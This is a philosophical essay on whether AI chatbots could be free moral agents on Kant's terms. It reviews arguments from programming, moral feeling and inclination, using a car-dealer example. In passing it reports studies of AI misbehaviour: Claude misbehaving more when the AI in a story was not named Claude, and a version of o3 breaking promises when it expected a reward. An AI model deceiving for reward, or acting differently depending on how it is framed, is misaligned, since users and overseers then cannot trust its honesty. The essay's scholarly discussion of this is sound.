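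Developers have far more control over a model's training than most parents have over a child's upbringing. They can choose almost every example in the last stages of training, and can retrain the model if they don't like the result, while a child goes to school, makes friends and hears other opinions. To make their advice examples, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite its answers to fit the document in which Anthropic sets out how it should behave. When they left out this step, the model misbehaved 19 per cent of the time. But a language model first learns from the writing of a vast number of people who disagree about almost everything, so it has more material for questioning its developers' values than a child in a strict and isolated sect has for questioning the sect's.

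There is also some evidence about how fully Claude had adopted the values it learned. Kutasov and colleagues found that its answers differed depending on whether they asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think. In one of the fictional dilemmas, the model also misbehaved more when the AI system in the story had a name other than Claude. A teenager who can recite her family's beliefs but answers differently when asked for her own hasn't fully adopted them. The comparison is imperfect, because the model may simply have linked the name "Claude" to the documents that described Claude's values. Still, if a motive weakens when the system has another name, there is reason to doubt that the motive is securely the system's own.

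One could also tell both the dealer and the chatbot where their honesty came from. If the dealer learned that her parents taught her to be honest only because it was good for the family business, she might decide that she had been a fool, or that the buyer needs a safe car whatever her parents were thinking. The second answer would suggest that she now has her own reason to be honest, but a well-trained chatbot or a well-drilled child could give the same answer. To learn more, we would have to see whether each still told buyers about the gearbox after the parents, or the developers, began to reward silence.

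## Whether a machine could be free on Kant's own terms

Kant compared unfree beings to machines, but he was writing about people, so the comparison doesn't by itself rule out free machines. It may seem to fit a chatbot because developers can retrain it whenever they dislike its answers.

### Turnspits and automata

In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant attacks the theory that a person acts freely as long as the causes of her action lie inside her. By that standard, he says, a clock moves freely too, because it turns its own hands without anyone pushing them (5:96). Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz had described the soul as a "spiritual automaton", moved by ideas rather than matter. Kant thinks such a being would be no freer than a wound-up turnspit (5:97).

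A few pages later he considers the worry that if God made us, the ultimate cause of everything we do lies outside us. Kant agrees that this would follow if we existed in time as things in themselves. A man would then be like one of the automata built by Jacques de Vaucanson, the French inventor of a mechanical flute player. Self-consciousness would make the man a "thinking automaton", but he would be deluded if he took his sense of his own spontaneity for freedom, because the first cause of his movements would be "in a foreign hand" (5:101).

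Kant does not think people are like this. He thinks God creates things in themselves and not appearances, so having a creator "cannot make the slightest difference" to whether we are free (5:102). His argument implies that nothing that exists only in time is free, machine or not, and whoever made it. To apply it to the chatbot, one would need a reason to think that a chatbot exists only in time and a person does not.

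According to e-flux (2026), philosophers since Descartes have used the machine to mark the boundary between determination and freedom. In *Kant Machine*, Yuk Hui instead asks whether a machine could know, judge and act morally. Several philosophers have argued on Kantian grounds that it could not.

### The argument from programming

Fedotova (2023), in *The Problem of the Possibility of an Artificial Moral Agent*, applies the Vaucanson passage directly to AI. Manna and Nath (2021), in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, reach the same conclusion. Their shared argument is roughly this:

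1. A will is free only if it gives itself its own law.
2. A machine gets its principles and goals from the people who make it.
3. Therefore any will it has is heteronomous, and it is not free.

Manna and Nath add that developers choose a machine's principles to please its users, so all its commands are what Kant calls hypothetical imperatives, which tell someone what to do *if* she wants a certain result. They think that even the categorical imperative would become hypothetical if someone programmed it into a machine, because it would then serve the programmer's goals. But this confuses a principle with the reason for teaching it. Parents who teach their daughter honesty because it helps the family business may still teach her to tell the truth whether or not it pays.

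The second premise is also true of people, who get their first principles from their upbringing. Fedotova addresses this difficulty by discussing the Kant scholar Barbara Herman, who holds that people need moral training before they can use the categorical imperative, since they must first notice that a situation raises a moral question. Fedotova asks whether this would make a person's will heteronomous from the start. She answers that awareness of the moral law has to come from within and cannot be taught. If so, a person can learn principles from others and still be autonomous, and getting its principles from others does not show that a machine is heteronomous either. The machine's autonomy would depend on whether it has this inner awareness, which the premise about programming does not establish.

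Fedotova also holds that if an AI system does something its makers did not intend, this is only an error for them to correct and not a sign of a will. On this view, nothing a machine did could count as its own act. Strict parents could use the same reasoning to dismiss a teenager's every disagreement as a fault in her upbringing.

Lisa Benossi and Sven Bernecker give a more careful version in *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Kim and Schönecker's collection of essays. On the reading they adopt, autonomy means that each person makes the moral law binding on herself, not that people invent the law. They think a robot cannot do this, whether engineers wrote the law into it or it learned the law from data. But if autonomy concerns only what makes the law binding, it shouldn't matter where the robot got the law, just as a new member of a chess club binds herself to rules that other people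 wrote.

Benossi and Bernecker have a better reason for their conclusion: they think robots merely follow rules blindly, and Kant defines the will as the capacity to act according to the *representation* of laws (4:412). A stone falls according to the law of gravity without having any idea of it. A chatbot is a harder case, since it can state a rule, apply it to a new example and point out when it has broken it. The fact that someone built the chatbot doesn't settle whether its representation of the rule guides what it does, but experimenters could investigate this, much as they could with a Minecraft agent's written plan.

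A defender of the argument might say that Kant's explanation of how creatures can be free doesn't help machines, because God creates outside time whereas engineers work in it. But parents also work in time, and Kant regards them as having brought a free being into the world, even though he admits in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that we cannot conceive how a physical process could produce one (6:280). If we can accept that a baby is free without knowing how this happens, the same ignorance is no objection to a machine's freedom.

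### The argument from moral feeling

In the same collection, Schönecker argues that a computer cannot have practical reason because it has no feelings:

1. A being that does not automatically do what it ought can recognise the moral law as binding only through a feeling of respect.
2. Computers feel nothing.
3. Therefore a computer cannot recognise that the moral law binds it.
4. Without this recognition, it has no practical reason.

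Schönecker thinks that reason, rather than feeling, tells us what is right. It does so by testing whether a maxim could be a law for everyone, and he allows that a computer might run such a test. He compares what the computer would lack to what Mary lacks in a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary knows every scientific fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what red looks like. Similarly, a computer might correctly conclude that a dealer ought to mention the gearbox without knowing what it is like to be under an obligation. It could act in accordance with duty, as Kant's prudent shopkeeper does, but not from duty.

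Some people also seem to lack this feeling. Fedotova reports Benossi and Bernecker's point that we hold sociopaths responsible although they may feel no moral emotions, while small children have plenty of feelings but are not yet responsible. She replies that moral feeling results from awareness of the moral law, so every autonomous being must have it, though feelings alone do not make a being autonomous. The sociopath remains a problem for this reply. If he lacks the feeling, he has no duties, which Kant would hardly accept. If he has it but shows no sign of it, a machine's lack of visible feeling is weak evidence that it feels nothing.

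Schönecker raises two problems for his own argument. The first concerns what Kant calls a holy will, such as God's, which always wills what is right and so never experiences the moral law as a command. If God has practical reason without feeling respect, perhaps a computer could too. Schönecker answers that God at least wills the good, whereas a computer has no will, because willing is always directed at something and a computer's states are not about anything. He acknowledges that this is controversial. It also changes the argument, since the computer's lack of practical reason would then follow from its having no will, whether or not it has feelings.

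The other problem is that computers might be able to feel. If minds evolved from unconscious matter, a mind might also arise in a computer. Schönecker accepts that this is possible but thinks it very unlikely. He argues that even a single living cell is extremely complex, and that a computer is so primitive by comparison that we have no more reason to attribute a mind to it than to a sewing machine. But complexity seems a poor guide to whether something has a mind, since a human liver contains billions of cells and feels nothing.

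Schönecker also claims that even a computer with feelings could not feel respect, because respect comes from reason and reason is not physical. But people have physical brains and, on Kant's view, also have reason. Unless Schönecker can show that a computer could not have reason too, he is assuming what he set out to prove.

### The argument from inclination

Duty, for Kant, is what the moral law becomes for a being whose desires may conflict with it. This suggests another argument:

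1. Only a being with inclinations that might oppose the moral law can have duties or act from duty.
2. Machines have no inclinations.
3. Therefore a machine cannot act from duty.

Even if this argument works, it does not show that machines are unfree. God has no inclinations either, and Kant does not think God is less free than we are. Thomas Powers, who wrote in 2006 about how one might build a Kantian machine, counted the lack of temptation as an advantage. A person may conclude that she ought to tell the truth and then lose her nerve, but a machine's output follows automatically from its conclusion. Manna and Nath object that a machine that cannot do otherwise has no choice, so "ought" does not apply to it.

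Machines may well have something like inclinations. Benossi and Bernecker observe that a self-driving car might face a conflict between protecting human life and a lesser goal such as its passengers' comfort. The late version of o3 that broke its promises when it believed this would be rewarded is a more striking case, because something in the model conflicted with honesty and usually determined what it did. One could reply that these are not inclinations because the systems do not feel them. But then the argument that machines lack inclinations depends on whether machines can feel, and adds little to Schönecker's.

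People can be free even when they have no contrary desire. Suppose the dealer has just inherited a fortune, likes the buyer and isn't tempted to lie. It would be odd to say that she was free yesterday, when she needed the money, but is not free today. The argument can at most require that a being be *capable* of temptation.

Fedotova discusses a consequence of this that Ryan Tonkens pointed out. A real Kantian agent would have to be able to do wrong, but people who want moral machines usually want them to prevent wrongdoing. She concludes that the project is pointless. That may be a good reason not to build such a machine, but it doesn't show that one is impossible.

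### Why observation cannot show that a machine is unfree

Kant says that the moral law is not limited to human beings. It applies to every finite being with reason and a will, and even to God (5:32). Manna and Nath concede in a note that he never explicitly excluded non-human moral agents. He also gives a defence of human freedom that seems to protect machines equally well:

1. Everything that anyone can observe about a machine, including its code and the activity in its processors, belongs to appearances.
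2. A complete natural explanation of an appearance is compatible with its having a free ground.
3. Therefore no observation can prove that a machine is unfree.

If engineers recorded every calculation that led the chatbot to mention the gearbox fault, the record would explain its answer as completely as Kant's imagined knowledge of a person's motives would explain her conduct. The chatbot's code therefore cannot prove that it is unfree if the dealer may still be free when her conduct is as predictable as an eclipse. On Kant's view, no human action departs from its natural causes. This undermines a common form of the argument from programming, that a machine cannot be free because it cannot depart from what its program and data determine.

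This parity gives us no reason to think that any machine *is* free. Nobody can prove by observation that a turnspit or a carrot is unfree either, so the lack of such proof doesn't make a machine any more likely to be free than they are.

Kant's reason for believing that people are free is their awareness of the moral law. The buyer has some grounds for thinking the dealer shares this awareness, since the dealer is a fellow human, although Saunders doubts that Kant can explain how anyone recognises freedom in others. The buyer has little evidence about the chatbot besides its words, which it might produce without any such awareness. A Kantian can therefore consistently think the dealer free and suspend judgement about the chatbot.

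It is also unclear what would be free. Kant attributes all of a person's actions to a single subject with one intelligible character. A chatbot's developers can run thousands of copies of the same network at once, each talking to a different customer and perhaps keeping no memory of the conversation. If one copy lies about a gearbox, the lie might belong to that copy, to the network all the copies share, or to something that existed only during the conversation. This problem does not arise for a human being, who has one body and one life. Anyone who claims that the chatbot is free should be able to say which of these they mean, though the problem does not prove that it is unfree.

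### Machines that act for reasons

Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, offers a way to call a machine autonomous without guessing at what lies behind appearances. He defines an action as behaviour that can be explained both by natural causes and by the agent's own reasons. A mosquito's bite has only a causal explanation, since nobody can sensibly suppose that the mosquito considered its hunger and decided to bite. A hiccup is not an action either, but holding one's breath to stop hiccuping is.

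Hooker imagines a household robot that stops washing the dishes. When its owner asks why, it replies that its joints are rusting and its mechanic has told it to avoid water until he can apply a protective coating. Hooker thinks that if the owner can regularly have such conversations with the robot, she can reasonably regard it as an agent, even if she knows its program well enough to predict everything it does. He adds that its makers could choose its personality and even its reasons in advance without making it less autonomous, because nature and society do the same to us.

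His definition needs a check on whether the robot's reasons are genuine. Suppose the mechanic applies the coating. If the robot goes back to washing dishes, rust was probably its reason for stopping. If it instead complains about the water temperature, and then about the smell of the soap, it may be making excuses.

Hooker derives his claim that autonomous machines are ethical from a version of Kant's universal law. Someone who lies because it is convenient must suppose that everyone with the same reason would lie too. But then nobody would believe such lies, and lying would no longer be convenient. Hooker concludes that the liar's reasons contradict themselves and so cannot explain the lie, which means that the lie was not an action. This makes wrongdoing impossible by definition. But the dealer who lies for two thousand dollars seems to have a clear reason, and Kant blames liars because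 he regards their lies as free acts. Hooker accepts much of this consequence. He proposes asking which incentives would lead people and machines to behave well, instead of who is responsible.

Kant would probably call Hooker's robot a spiritual automaton. Its reasons are ideas that its makers arranged in advance, and Kant would not care whether they were good reasons. Hooker says he follows Kant in treating a person's reasons as a second explanation alongside natural causes, rather than as further causes. But for Kant, the second explanation is true because the person has a free ground outside time. Hooker requires only that the explanation be reasonable to give, and says his theory sidesteps the problem of freedom and determinism. A compatibilist could accept the autonomy he describes, but Kant meant something else by the word.

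### Following Kant without being a moral agent

Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, avoids the question of machine freedom in another way. She agrees that AI systems are not moral agents in Kant's sense, since they are neither independent of outside causes nor able to give themselves the moral law. But she thinks they can still follow his principles. They "don't have to be moral agents themselves," she says in the University of Kansas' *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds*. Similarly, a young child may tell the truth because she has seen her parents do so, and her honesty is good even though she doesn't yet understand why it matters.

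Sanwoolu proposes that an AI system should form a maxim for what it is about to do and test whether everyone could act on it. But the result depends on what the maxim includes. Suppose someone promised Toby $5,000 only because Toby threatened her. "I will break my promise" fails the test, while "I will break a promise that someone forced me to make" may pass. People need practical judgement to see that the threat matters. Sanwoolu thinks that transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, do something equivalent when they weigh the parts of a text against each other.

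Her example gives mixed support for this. In 2024 she told Google's Gemini that Harry had baked bread in an inefficient oven, and asked it to apply the categorical imperative. Its first answer was that Harry was willing to waste energy, that resources would run out if everyone did the same, and that he had acted unethically. Its answers included the possibility that he could not afford a better oven only after she asked for other maxims. A person with good judgement would have thought of this before condemning Harry. Newer models may do better, and asking for several maxims at the start might help.

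Schönecker considers the opposite argument, that a machine could never have judgement because it has only rules. Kant pointed out that we cannot use a rule to apply every rule, since we would then need another rule to apply that one (A133/B172), so at some point a person just has to see that the case fits. Schönecker declines to defend the argument against machines because he thinks a quick intuitive judgement might itself follow rules that we are not aware of. The regress is no special problem for machines either, since even a thermostat switches on the heating without a second rule for applying the first.

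Sanwoolu's proposal could help a dealership that wants an honest chatbot. It also shows why correct Kantian conclusions are poor evidence of Kantian freedom, since she designed it for systems she believes lack it.

### Whether a machine acts under the idea of freedom

Suppose a customer asks about the gearbox and the chatbot, before answering, writes "I must decide what to say." If a person wrote this, we would take it as a sign that she was acting under the idea of freedom. But the chatbot learned to write from people who often talk about their decisions. It would probably produce the sentence whether or not it took its judgement to rest on reasons, so the sentence is very weak evidence that it acts under that idea.

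The word "I" makes it easy to forget this. Kant says that we never meet a thinking being in outer experience, and can represent one only by transferring our own self-consciousness to something else (A347/B405). The customer does so almost automatically when she reads the chatbot's sentence. Schönecker suggests that thinking may not require an "I". If thinking consists in combining information into a judgement, a control unit might do it without being aware of itself. He denies that this is possible for feeling, because a feeling must be felt by someone. If he is right, the chatbot might reason correctly about gearboxes even if the "I" in its sentence refers to nobody.

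Experiments could provide better evidence than the sentence does, for example by testing whether the chatbot reconsiders a judgement when it learns of a bias, as Reath thinks anyone who judges should. Suppose an experimenter finds that the chatbot is less likely to mention a fault to customers who make spelling mistakes. After it has failed to mention a fault, she tells it about this influence in half of the conversations. In the other half, she blames something she knows has no effect, such as the day of the week. If the chatbot has only learned how people respond to accusations of bias, it may apologise and change its answer equally often in both. If it holds its judgement to a standard, it should reconsider the case without the irrelevant detail, and change its answer mainly when that detail had affected its judgement.

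She could also tell the chatbot that another program has already chosen the answer the customer will see. Like Betty with her two buttons, it would then have no reason to keep weighing what to say, though it might have reason to warn the customer. If it still deliberated at the same length, its talk of deciding would look more like a habit of speech.

A more ambitious experiment would be to train a model on text that never mentions choice, decision or freedom, and see whether it came to distinguish what it would do from what would merely happen. If it did, it could not have copied the distinction from us. But people write about choices so often that removing every mention might leave too little text to train on.

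A chatbot could pass all of these tests, and Lloyd's, without being free in Kant's sense. Kant's thinking automaton might also pass them and sincerely say "I must decide", but it would still be mistaken in believing itself free.

Kant's argument in the *Groundwork* sets a less strict condition. Such a being would have the duties of a free being as long as it could act only under the idea of freedom. If the chatbot really could not judge without taking its judgement to rest on reasons, it would therefore have the same duty as the dealer to tell the truth about a gearbox. However, the objection about the pocket calculator would apply here too.
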